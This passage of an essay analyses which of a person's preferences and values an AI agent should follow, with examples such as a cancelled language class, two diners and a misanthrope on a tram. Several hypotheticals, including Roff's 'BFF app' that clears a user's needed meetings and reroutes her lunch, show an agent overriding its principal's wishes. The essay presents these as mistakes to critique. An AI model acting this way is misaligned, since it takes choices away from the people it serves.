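Roff thinks the agent is less equipped to deal with side effects than a human utilitarian, who at least has moral feelings and some idea of competing aims. She finds two remedies inadequate. Designers could give the agent several objectives, but it would then lack a principled way to choose among them. They could instead let it work out the objective for itself, but she objects, citing David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Even an agent that has correctly learned what a person values hasn't learned that it ought to act on those values.

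Roff suspects that when people ask for an agent without negative side effects, they mostly mean one that does what they want and doesn't harm their own interests. As a counterexample, she imagines a misanthrope who secretly wants to pinch people for pleasure. It seems a beneficial agent shouldn't give him detailed plans for doing so. She concludes that the agent would have to know both his value set and the "moral" value set, and be able to arbitrate between them.

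This isn't yet an example of a side effect. If he asks for a plan for pinching people, pinching is the task, and the request itself is wrong. Suppose instead that he asks for a route to the station, and the agent, which has learned what he enjoys, puts him on a packed tram although an empty one leaves at the same time. The task didn't require the packed tram, so the passengers he pinches suffer from a side effect that is good by his own values.

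Roff's requirement may still be too strong. An agent needn't rank values that all favour the same action, as they usually do in the vase example. It also doesn't need a complete moral theory to spare the passengers, since it could give their interests some weight. A designer who builds this in adopts a moral principle, but a modest one that most people share. A ranking becomes hard to avoid when no available action satisfies everything a person values.

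### Six things an agent could follow

"Doing what the principal wants" can mean several things, and they come apart in practice.

| The agent follows her | Meaning | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally says | An agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles and never finished the race |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her words | She may be misinformed, or intend something harmful |
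| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | The same behaviour fits many different preferences, and rare emergencies leave little evidence |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | She may still want to hurt herself or others |
| Interests | What is good for her | Stealing may be in her interest |
| Values | What she or her society believes the agent ought to do | People disagree, so someone has to decide whose beliefs count |

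In the misanthrope's case, the choice of which values count can change which tram the agent picks. He said nothing about trams, so his instructions permit either one. If the agent follows his revealed preferences, it will choose the packed tram. His informed preferences will favor the same tram if he already knows how much pinching hurts. Whether pinching is in his interest depends on the theory of well-being. Only the last candidate gives the agent a direct reason to choose the empty tram, and only if the agent follows his society's moral beliefs or he has some of his own that condemn pinching.

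An agent that follows values can also use the other candidates, such as a person's wishes. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else, and an agent built on it could follow its principal's wishes within that limit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that alignment research should stop treating human preferences as basic, both in describing how people decide and in judging how they should.

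Many side effects involve no strangers on a tram, though, and the conflict is within one person. Philosophers and economists have suggested several grounds for giving some of her values less weight than others. (Whether an agent can tell her moral convictions from her other preferences is a separate matter.)

### False beliefs

Suppose a woman puts poisonous wild mushrooms in the fridge for dinner, believing they are chanterelles. Her agent recognises them while making room for the shopping and throws them out. It acted against her wish to keep the mushrooms, but that wish depended on a mistake. If we count only her informed preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew the facts, the agent did nothing wrong. The case for informed preferences is strongest here because correcting her mistake serves something she already wants, a safe dinner.

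Asking what a person would want with all the facts can rule out preferences that have nothing wrong with them. A man may prefer not to know whether he carries the gene for an incurable disease. If we imagine him with all the facts, he already knows the test result and can no longer choose to stay ignorant. We could ask instead what the informed man would want for his uninformed self, but he may have changed so much that his advice no longer suits the man he was.

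Information also doesn't make a pointless aim worthwhile. The woman who spent ten years recording number plates may know every relevant fact and still want her list. Some philosophers therefore hold that rationality requires people to have worthwhile ends as well as correct beliefs. They disagree about which ends qualify, so an agent that used this standard would need to choose between their views.

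### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Course notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the more specific desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act.

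Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want it to make him take the drug. The unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because he wants his craving not to move him. When it does, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

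This gives an agent a reason to discount the addict's craving. If he asks the agent to stock the kitchen and it adds cigarettes because he always buys them, it has followed the desire he disowns. The standard also comes from the addict, not from a doctor or a designer.

But a person's second-order volitions can be worse than the desires they condemn. Imagine a girl whose family has taught her that music is sinful. She loves playing the piano and wishes she didn't. An agent that favoured her second-order volition might sell the piano to make room for a bookcase. The same course notes raise the possibility that someone could be freer by acting on a first-order desire, and the question of why we should stop at the second order. Perhaps the girl also wishes she felt less ashamed of her love of music.

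Gary Watson pressed this last point in 1975. Frankfurt had suggested that a person can end the series by making a "decisive commitment" to one desire, and Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded his account of such a commitment was "terribly obscure". Scanlon mentions another view, on which a desire may belong to a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires. The girl's love of music could then be as much her own as her shame, especially if she plays every day.

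### Earlier and later selves

People also disagree with themselves over time. A common model of present bias multiplies all future utility by an extra factor β:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Here uₜ is the utility at time t, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces all future utility by the same proportion. This β is unrelated to the one in the future-task method. Suppose that β = 0.7, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and filling in a tax return takes 6 units of effort but brings a benefit of 8 the next day. A week ahead, the plan is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, so the person intends to do it. When the day comes, it is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so she puts it off.

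Either the choice she made in advance or the one she makes in the moment could be a mistake. She made the first at a distance from the temptation, which is a reason to follow it. An agent that deletes her appointment to do her tax form because she always ignores it seems to be following the wrong choice. But a man who signs up in August for outdoor swimming at dawn may have no idea how cold the water is in January. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe both positions and conclude that choices alone can't show which is right.

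The conflict is sharper when a person's earlier and later selves barely share a point of view. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman called Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order, and he described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment should she develop dementia.

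Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, in what a person thinks makes her life good as a whole. Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, and the wish behind her directive is a critical one. As *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains, he thought that ignoring the directive would compromise her autonomy and dignity, and would be crueller than following it. He didn't deny that the choice is hard. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he treats the comfort of a person with dementia and her earlier wish not to be a burden as competing interests of the same person. He acknowledges that many theories of personal identity deny that she is still the same person.

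The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees with him, and in *Advance Care Planning* she gives three reasons to limit such directives. The people who sign them face barriers to an informed choice, they are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following the directive may harm the patient as she is now. The first two reasons concern false beliefs, so they would lose their force if Margo had foreseen her condition accurately, but the third would still apply. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, discusses a patient who has lost her sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things. If such a patient can still value things, the dispute is between her earlier values and her present values, rather than her present pleasures.

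### Preferences adapted to deprivation

In a fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to illustrate preferences that people form because their options are poor. Amartya Sen observed that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone raised in better circumstances.

Suppose a household agent divides the food according to preferences it has learned from what each person says and does. The grandmother has always eaten last and says a small portion suits her. If the agent takes this at face value, she will keep getting the least because she always has. Sen and Martha Nussbaum would instead consider what people are able to do and be, including whether they are well nourished. This gives the agent a reason to offer her more, even if she has learned to ask for little.

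But adaptation alone can't be enough reason to discount a preference. A man who lost his sight at forty may have come to love radio plays, which he never listened to before. He formed this preference because other options had closed, just as the fox did, but an agent that deleted his recordings would still harm him. We could say that the grandmother's preference makes her accept an injustice and that his does not. That seems correct, but it relies on a view about what people are owed, which we can't get from her history alone.

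### Adding the preferences together

None of these grounds works in every case, so an agent might do better to combine all of a person's preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates a procedure that aims to capture all of a simple agent's contradictory and incomplete preferences in a single utility function.

The procedure starts from partial preferences, each of which compares two possibilities in a person's mental picture of a situation. The possibilities differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and each preference is weighted by how strongly she holds it. Nobody has every relevant preference in mind at once, so the procedure also includes those she would form when asked short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long series could create preferences she didn't have before.

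The next step is to group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, put them on a common scale and take their weighted sum. This turns many contradictions into compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent games online.

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as "I want to be more generous". In this procedure, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to, but don't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person. The girl's shame would therefore lower the weight of her love of music without reducing it to zero.

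The procedure also filters out false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the utility function keeps his wish for happiness and respect, and an AI that follows it would steer him away from the relationship. But the procedure doesn't filter out malice. A bigot's synthesized preferences are still bigoted, and the misanthrope's still include pinching. Correcting for that requires something from outside the person, such as other people's preferences or a list of rights.

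The procedure also depends on steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Someone may value conscious happiness without knowing how to tell whether a given physical system is conscious, so it isn't clear how to extend the preference to unfamiliar beings. And because the procedure constructs the utility function instead of discovering it, there is no independent record of a person's "real" preferences to check the result against. If a machine tells her what she truly prefers, she is quite likely to disagree.

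### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel avoid weights by separating the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how an outside planner evaluates it. Examples are the moment of choosing, the order of a list, or a number that someone has just mentioned. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary conditions. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, their rule doesn't rank them.

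This ranking can't be circular, because the person has to choose something from any set of options (taking nothing counts when it is one of the options). If a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a, she couldn't choose any of the three when offered them all, because a would rule out b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a.

The rule can leave several options acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who chooses strawberry jam over any other single flavour, but takes no jam when offered thirty flavours. Perhaps she really wants no jam, or perhaps thirty flavours overwhelmed her. Since she has chosen strawberry jam over no jam in one situation and no jam over strawberry in another, both remain acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule of this kind ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

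When a person is present-biased, the rule leaves many options unranked. Suppose again that β = 0.7 and δ can be ignored, and compare a treat worth 6 on Wednesday with one worth 8 on Thursday. On Tuesday they are worth 4.2 and 5.6 to her, so she decides to wait. On Wednesday the smaller treat is worth 6 and the larger one still 5.6, so she takes the smaller one. Because her choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the two treats. If Thursday's treat were worth 10, she would choose to wait on both days, and the rule would rank it higher.

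More strangely, the rule doesn't rank 8 on Thursday above 6 on Thursday. If she could also have a treat worth 5.7 on Wednesday, she can foresee on Tuesday that she would take it instead of waiting for the 8. On Tuesday she values that treat at only 0.7 × 5.7 = 3.99, while she values committing herself to the 6 on Thursday at 4.2. So she may sensibly choose the 6 even though the 8 was available.

The problem grows as the benefits get further away. If each period is a day and β = 0.95, one benefit thirty days away ranks above another on that same day only if it is more than about 4.4 times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement. To make the rule more useful, they allow an evaluator to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion or under manipulation. They want these exclusions to be explicit and,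 where possible, based on objective criteria.

### The cancelled class

A woman asks her AI agent to free up two hours a week, and it cancels her Tuesday Portuguese class. The cancellation is a side effect because the task didn't require it. The agent could have dropped a weekly video call that she would be glad to lose. She has skipped six of the last ten classes, usually because she was tired. But she says she values the class, she has enrolled again every September, and she would keep it if she thought about it calmly with all the facts.

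| What counts | Is the cancellation a negative side effect? |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | No, since it lightens her week as she asked |
| Her intentions | Probably, since she is unlikely to have meant something she says she values |
| Revealed preferences, judged by attendance | No, since she stays at home more often than she goes |
| Informed preferences | Yes, since she would keep the class |
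| Second-order volitions | Yes, if she wants her wish to learn to prevail over her tiredness |
| Her choices in advance | Yes, since she enrols every year |
| Her choices on the night | Usually not |
| Preferences corrected for adaptation | Yes, if she skips because she has learned to think that languages are not for people like her |
| Her interests | Only if the class does her more good than the rest |
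| Her moral values | Only if they bear on it, for example because she promised a classmate to come |
| Synthesis of partial preferences | It depends on the weights |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule, for single evenings | No verdict |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule, for whole terms | Yes |

The synthesis depends on the weights. Suppose a free evening has a weight of 5 and learning Portuguese a weight of 3, and she also has a meta-preference that tiredness should decide less of her life. If that meta-preference lowers the free evening to 4 and raises learning to 4.5, the cancellation was bad for her, but if it raises learning only to 3.75, the cancellation was good for her. Nothing she has said or done determines which adjustment is right.

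Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives different answers depending on whether the options are evenings or terms. She goes to class on some Tuesdays and stays at home on others, so the rule ranks neither kind of evening above the other. But she has never chosen a term without the class over one in which she is enrolled and goes when she feels up to it. If this is true of every choice she would make, the enrolled term ranks higher, and the agent has made her worse off. Terms seem the better description of the options because the agent cancelled the whole course, not one evening.

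In this case the agent didn't need to settle any of this, because dropping the video call was acceptable under every rule in the table. If the class had been the only thing in her week that could be dropped, cancelling it would have been necessary for the task and so not a side effect. The agent would then have had to consider whether she would still want a lighter week if it meant losing the class.

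### Is it paternalistic to discount someone's values?

An agent that protects the class because the woman would keep it "on reflection" claims to know better than she did when she stayed on the sofa. This is a serious objection, especially if the agent acts for millions of people and applies its designer's idea of reflection to them all. Economists have often shared this worry. According to Bernheim and Rangel, anyone who distinguishes the utility behind people's choices from their "true" utility must either make paternalistic judgments or find another measure of well-being. Bernheim argues that approaches based on well-being have serious conceptual problems, and he prefers to define welfare directly by choice.

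The objection still applies if all the principal's values count equally, because someone has to decide what to count. Staying at home wins by six to four if each Tuesday is one vote, but the class wins every time if each September is one vote. Equal weights also override her own view of her values, since she doesn't think her tiredness should count as much as her wish to learn. Even Bernheim and Rangel's rule depends on which conditions the evaluator treats as ancillary, and the agent still has to do something where the rule gives no ranking. Similarly, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* replies to the objection that utilitarianism makes us choose between incomparable situations by saying that the creation of powerful AI will arguably force us to choose.

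Some ways of discounting desires are nevertheless more paternalistic than others. Frankfurt's standard and the synthesis of partial preferences both rely on the person's own view of her desires, although an outsider has to work out what that view is. An agent that corrects the grandmother's preferences for deprivation, or judges whether a hobby is worthwhile, needs a standard that the person herself may reject.

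What the agent does with its verdict also matters. If it leaves the class in her calendar, she can still stay at home on Tuesday. Cancelling the class takes away an option she sometimes uses. An agent that booked her a taxi to the class and locked the television would be enforcing the same values by restricting her freedom to ignore them. The charge of paternalism is much stronger against that agent than against one that merely declines to cancel.

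## Can an agent tell a person's preferences from their moral values?

The Portuguese class might have involved a moral value if the woman had promised a classmate that she would come. An agent that cancelled the class could make up for the lost lesson by booking another, but that wouldn't help the classmate she let down. So an agent that has caused a side effect may need to know whether it frustrated a preference or made its principal act against a moral value.

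### Two diners and one restaurant

Suppose Mina and Tom both avoid a restaurant near their office. Mina thinks the food is bad. Tom likes the food, but he thinks it is wrong to give money to an owner who keeps the waiters' tips. Each asks an AI agent to book a table nearby. Both agents book that restaurant, although an equally convenient one had room, and it is too late to cancel. As an apology, each agent gives its user a voucher for a good dinner somewhere else. The voucher makes up for Mina's bad meal, but it doesn't make up for Tom's, because he will still have given the owner his money.

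The agents could not have predicted this from past bookings. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp( β · E[U(c)] )

The probability that a person makes choice c rises with its expected utility to her. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. (This is not the β used for present bias.) Suppose that β = 1 and that, all things considered, the restaurant is worth 2 units less than its rival to both diners. In the model, each diner then picks it with probability e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12, or about one time in eight.

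The prediction is the same whether the 2 units come from taste or from conscience. An agent that starts out thinking taste is four times as likely as conscience will still think so after a thousand bookings. It needs another kind of evidence, and which kind depends on how taste and conscience differ.

### Two rankings in one person

The economist John Harsanyi thought that everybody has two sets of preferences. He called them subjective and ethical in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and personal and moral in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). Personal preferences guide a person's everyday behaviour. They needn't be selfish, but they give more weight to her own interests and those of her family and friends than to those of strangers. Moral preferences give everybody's interests the same weight, and guide her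 thinking in the possibly very rare moments when she makes herself take an impartial view.

To find her moral preferences, she can imagine that she has an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Harsanyi argues that a rational person in this position would choose whatever gives the highest average utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Suppose a household agent can run a noisy washing machine at night, when electricity is cheap, or during the day. Running it at night is worth 6 to the agent's principal, and running it during the day is worth 5. For each of her four neighbours, a noisy night is worth 2 and a quiet night is worth 5. She personally prefers the night. But the average across the five people is (6 + 4 × 2)/5 = 2.8 for the night and (5 + 4 × 5)/5 = 5 for the day, so she morally prefers the day, even if she never thinks about it.

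Harsanyi also held that people who agree about the facts, including how to compare one person's utility with another's, would in theory have the same moral preferences. If so, an agent could learn just one moral ranking for everybody and a personal ranking for each principal.

But many convictions don't fit this definition. A man who refuses pork for religious reasons may agree that nobody would be worse off if he ate it. He believes he must refuse it, but that belief doesn't come from an impartial average, so Harsanyi would have to count it as a personal preference, like a dislike of olives. Tom's conviction might not fit either, because one dinner makes almost no difference to the waiters and six people would enjoy the food.

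### Choosing against one's own welfare

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made a different distinction, between sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when she helps others partly because their troubles make her feel worse. She acts from commitment when she does something because she thinks she should, even though she expects another option to leave her better off. If the thought of the waiters would spoil Tom's evening, he could be staying away out of sympathy, but if he would have a lovely evening and stays away anyway, he is acting from commitment.

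Economists often infer what is good for people from what they choose, but this inference fails when people choose out of commitment. An agent that sees Tom turn down the restaurant may wrongly conclude that he would have had a bad time there, even though its record of his choices is accurate.

Expected welfare alone isn't a reliable sign of commitment, though. When Tom is tired, he might enjoy staying at home more than going out, and still be staying away on principle. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that motivates the choice, not in the welfare the person expects from it. That seems right, but it makes the agent's job more difficult, because reasons are harder to observe than outcomes.

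Commitment also causes trouble for desire theories of well-being. In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out that the simplest of these theories makes self-sacrifice impossible. To sacrifice herself, a person has to act voluntarily, know what she is doing, and end up worse off than she could have been. But if she acts voluntarily and knows the facts, she is presumably doing what she most wants, all things considered. If her well-being consists in getting what she most wants, her choice can't leave her worse off.

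Most of us would say that a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger gives something up. Suppose her wish to keep her health and avoid the operation has a strength of 10, and her wish for the stranger to live has a strength of 15. If both wishes count towards her well-being, the donation leaves her better off by 5, and an agent that arranged it has done her a favour.

Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that could not exist unless the person existed. The stranger could live even if she didn't exist, so that wish doesn't count and she has lost 10. This gives the right answer about the kidney, but it does not separate moral values from other desires. The rule excludes Tom's wish that the waiters keep their tips but counts his wish to be a decent person, since that requires Tom to exist. It also seems to exclude some wishes that aren't moral, such as the number-plate collector's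 wish for her record to outlast her.

### Preferences about other people's lives

In 1945 the University of Texas Law School rejected a Black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed it to admit only white students. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1976, Ronald Dworkin asked what was wrong with defending such a policy on the grounds that it satisfied more preferences than it frustrated. He answered that some preferences should not count, and he distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about which goods or opportunities other people get.

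In one of Dworkin's examples, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays, so the theatre wins on personal preferences. Another 20 people would never use either but admire athletes. If the town counts their external preferences, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin calls this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from somebody else's pleasure in her having a pool. The theatregoers would also lose if the 20 voted against the theatre because they thought plays immoral, and the reason would then be other people's disapproval of them.

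Tom's objection to the restaurant is largely an external preference, since it concerns what the waiters get. An agent that counted only personal preferences would ignore it and book the table. But Dworkin's argument is about what officials may count when they add up a whole community's preferences, so it gives a personal agent no reason to disregard its principal's conscience when choosing where he eats.

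Dworkin admits that personal and external preferences can be impossible to separate. He thinks a white student's preference for white classmates, which seems to be a personal preference about his own company, often depends on contempt for Black people as a group. When it does, he says, no practical test could distinguish the personal part from the external part.

### Whose values does an assistant serve?

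AI researchers often use the word "values" for both preferences and moral values. In a 2017 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Roff reports that when she pressed people in the field on what they meant by value-aligned AI, they typically said it would follow "the user's values". She thinks this means the user's preferences, or what is valuable from one person's point of view. An objective value, such as a right to life, would hold regardless of what anyone preferred.

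To show why this matters, Roff imagines an assistant called the BFF app, designed to be its user's best friend. The app decides that the user is stressed and clears her meetings, although she needs to attend them. When she asks for directions to lunch with a friend, it decides that she has enough friends and takes her somewhere remote instead. Roff says it would be far worse if the user had misanthropic preferences and the app learned to maximise them. She concludes that a value-aligned assistant has to understand rights and obligations, and know when to refuse.

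Her examples support this conclusion to different degrees. The cleared meetings and the missed lunch are mistakes about what the user wants, and an app that better understood the user's preferences would avoid them. Only the example of the misanthrope shows that an app could get someone's preferences exactly right and still do harm.

A reader commented on the post that a single person's utility function must already include the effects on her community, because otherwise the agent's choices would be so greedy that she herself would find them unacceptable. The reader made an exception for extreme narcissists.

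We can write this reply as a formula, in which w is the weight that the principal gives to other people:

U = (effect on her) + w · (effect on others)

Roff's post also mentions an assistant that collects medicine from a pharmacy and ought to wait its turn. Suppose pushing in saves the principal 3 minutes and delays the rest of the queue by 10 minutes in total. Pushing in is worth 3 − 10w to her, where w is the weight she gives to other people's time. She would rather the assistant waited if w is above 0.3, but the narcissist, whose w is 0, wants it to push in. A misanthrope with w = −0.2 values pushing in at 3 + 2 = 5, and he would give up a minute of his own time to waste 10 of theirs, since −1 + 2 = 1.

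The reader is probably right about most people, whose w is positive for at least the people around them. But on this view the agent protects strangers only as much as its principal cares about them. The formula also omits convictions that don't depend on effects. For example, no value of w can represent the fact that Tom would refuse to eat at the restaurant even if his visit made no difference to the waiters.

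Russell, who talks about preferences to avoid bringing in morality, has a better answer to the case of Tom. Tom's complete ranking of futures would place "dinner there, plus a voucher" below "dinner elsewhere", while Mina's would place it above. An agent that knew Tom's whole ranking would not need to know that his reason was moral.

However, no agent will have the whole ranking. An agent has to predict a person's preferences in new situations from a few observations, and knowing the person's reasons helps. Mina may want to try the restaurant again if it hires a new chef, while Tom may want to if the owner starts handing over the tips. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that a model of people's preferences is unlikely to extend to new options in ways they would endorse unless it includes their reasons.

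Russell does not treat all preferences alike either. In a reply that Gardels published, he says that if somebody's religious belief requires killing you for no other good reason, your right to life wins every time. In the same exchange, he mentions a simple utilitarian AI that adds up everyone's utilities. Suppose a victim's death lowers her utility by 1,000 units and raises each believer's by 1 unit. With 1,001 believers, such an AI would favour killing her. For the right to life to win "every time", the agent needs a rule that limits what the believers' preferences can justify.

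### Leaving out malicious preferences

One such rule would be to ignore malice. Harsanyi defined social utility in terms of people's preferences but excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and resentment. He argued that utilitarians care about other people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards someone doesn't oblige us to help him hurt a third person. Dworkin's rule against external preferences is much broader and would also exclude a father's wish for his daughter to do well.

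The broader rule may miss the misanthrope who likes pinching people, because he wants to do it for his own enjoyment, which looks like a personal preference. Harsanyi's rule catches him, but it requires somebody to recognise malice, which isn't always easy. A woman who wants her former boss to lose his job may be vindictive, or she may think that he bullied people and should not be in charge of anyone. If the agent decides which it is, it has made a moral judgement, which the word "preferences" was meant to avoid.

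### How an agent could find out

Tom's conviction and Mina's distaste differ in ways that an agent could check.

| What the agent asks or tries | Mina (food) | Tom (tips) | When the answer misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a good dinner elsewhere make up for this one? | Yes | No | Someone with a violent dislike of the food may refuse any voucher, and someone with a weak conviction may accept one |
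| What would put it right? | Better food | Tips for the waiters | She may not know, or may want both |
| Do you mind if your colleagues eat there without you? | No | Yes | Some people hold only themselves to a standard, such as a vow |
| If you stopped feeling this way, would it be fine to go? | Yes | No | People are poor at imagining a change in themselves |

Compensation is the test that bears most directly on side effects, because it concerns what the agent should do after making a mistake. The test works better if the agent varies the kind of compensation as well as the amount. A donation to the waiters might satisfy Tom when no voucher would, but it would do nothing for Mina.

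The last question in the table tests whether the reason depends on the desire. Mina avoids the food because she dislikes it, so if she came to like it, she would have no reason to avoid it. Tom can imagine growing so used to the owner's habits that he no longer minds them, but he would probably say that it would still be wrong to go and that he would have become a worse person.

How an agent phrases a question can determine which answer it gets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a hypothetical example in which most people say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The same people might say no if asked whether the model should do this, all things considered. Averaging the answers about enjoyment would be a reasonable way to measure people's immediate welfare, but not to find out what they think is right.

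These tests also assume that the agent's principal has one clear reason. Suppose a third colleague, Lena, learned about the tips years ago, stopped going, and now finds the thought of the food revolting. She would refuse the voucher and disapprove of her colleagues' dinner, but she still wouldn't want to eat there if the owner reformed. Her case resembles that of Dworkin's student, except that her distaste came from a better source, her objection to the owner's conduct.

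### What psychologists have measured

If moral convictions are only strong preferences, an agent could skip these tests and just measure how strong a preference is. To examine this possibility, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ask people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs and convictions, typically on a five-point scale. They also ask how extreme, important and certain the position is, so that they can separate moral conviction from the strength of the position.

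In four studies published in 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found that moral conviction made a difference even after controlling for the strength of the attitude. People with stronger moral conviction wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, whether the other person was a friend or just the owner of a shop they used. One study found the same for physical distance. In another, groups discussed an issue on which they disagreed, and stronger moral conviction went with less goodwill and cooperation and more difficulty agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute. The researchers measured people's convictions rather than assigning them, so the studies can't prove that conviction caused the differences, but they support the test of whether a person minds what others do.

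In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. Other participants read about a tragic trade-off, in which the administrator could save only one of two children. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

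Participants thought better of the administrator when he took a long time over the tragic choice, but worse of him when he took a long time over the taboo choice, even if he ended up saving the boy. If a life and a sum of money were just two amounts of utility, thinking carefully about a large decision should count in his favour in both cases. An agent might similarly offend its principal by showing her a careful calculation of what her conscience was worth, whatever the result.

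Offering money can also make things worse. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 46% of whom believed that it was never permissible to give up part of the land, however great the benefit. In this group, adding a material incentive to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced opposition. A restaurant booking is a much smaller matter, but sending Tom a voucher resembles the material incentive, and getting the owner to apologise to the waiters resembles the symbolic concession.

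A 1997 study by Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess, which is closer to the restaurant example, compared people who avoided meat for their health with people who avoided it for moral reasons. The moral vegetarians gave more reasons, avoided a wider range of animal foods and found meat more disgusting. The two groups liked the taste of meat about equally, though the researchers had expected the moral vegetarians to like it less. So a person can object morally to a food and still like its taste, as the principal does with veal. The difference in disgust shows that the feelings that accompany a conviction can still change, as Lena's did.

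These results suggest that moral convictions differ from strong preferences on average. They don't show that a person's moral values form a separate set that an agent could identify once and then consult. Skitka's scale has degrees, with no point at which a preference becomes a conviction. People also disagree about which issues are moral, so a designer can't list moral topics in advance. According to Rozin and colleagues, smoking in America acquired a moral meaning within a few decades.

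Moral convictions also differ from religious ones. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) surveyed Americans before and after a Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less to decide it, while those with stronger religious convictions trusted it more. Because most of this research measures attitudes to one issue at a time, it provides little evidence about whether a person's convictions form a moral value set with an order of priority. An agent can reasonably ask whether Tom's objection to this restaurant is moral, but it has much less reason to infer from his answer how he ranks fairness against loyalty.

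### Following the norms of a role

Some philosophers and computer scientists would rather not make an agent's good behaviour depend on separating a person's preferences from their moral values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the standards for being a good assistant.

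They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and doesn't carry a preference over from one context to another without good reason. When two options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. It also respects other people, so it might dissuade someone who wants to hurt somebody in anger, and might refuse a direct request to cause harm.

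On this view, a good assistant doesn't put the misanthrope on the packed tram, and it needn't work out whether his wish to pinch people is personal, external or malicious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that AI companies already do something similar when they train language models on human judgements. The people who compare a model's answers usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless the answers are, rather than report what they would like for themselves, even though the industry calls their judgements preferences.

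But the proposal still requires the distinction, because to respect Tom's values, an assistant must know that his objection to the restaurant is a value and not a passing mood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a model of human decisions that would help with this. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, combines the results as far as she can, and then decides. Mina gives the restaurant a low score for food, and Tom gives it a low score for fairness. They reach the same decision by different steps, and an agent that represented those steps would know how each of them would react to a new chef. The researchers accept that decisions alone may not reveal which standards people use. They suggest that language models, which have learned from human text how people use words like "fair", could supply some of the missing knowledge.

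Another difficulty is deciding who defines the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to society, and they warn that if most of the people judging a model's answers don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, the model will probably cause harm. A role can also conflict with the principal's conscience. People might agree that a good assistant treats all lawful restaurants alike. That would be a sensible rule against bias, but it would also allow the assistant to send Tom to the one restaurant he thinks it is wrong to go to.

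### Putting safety before morality

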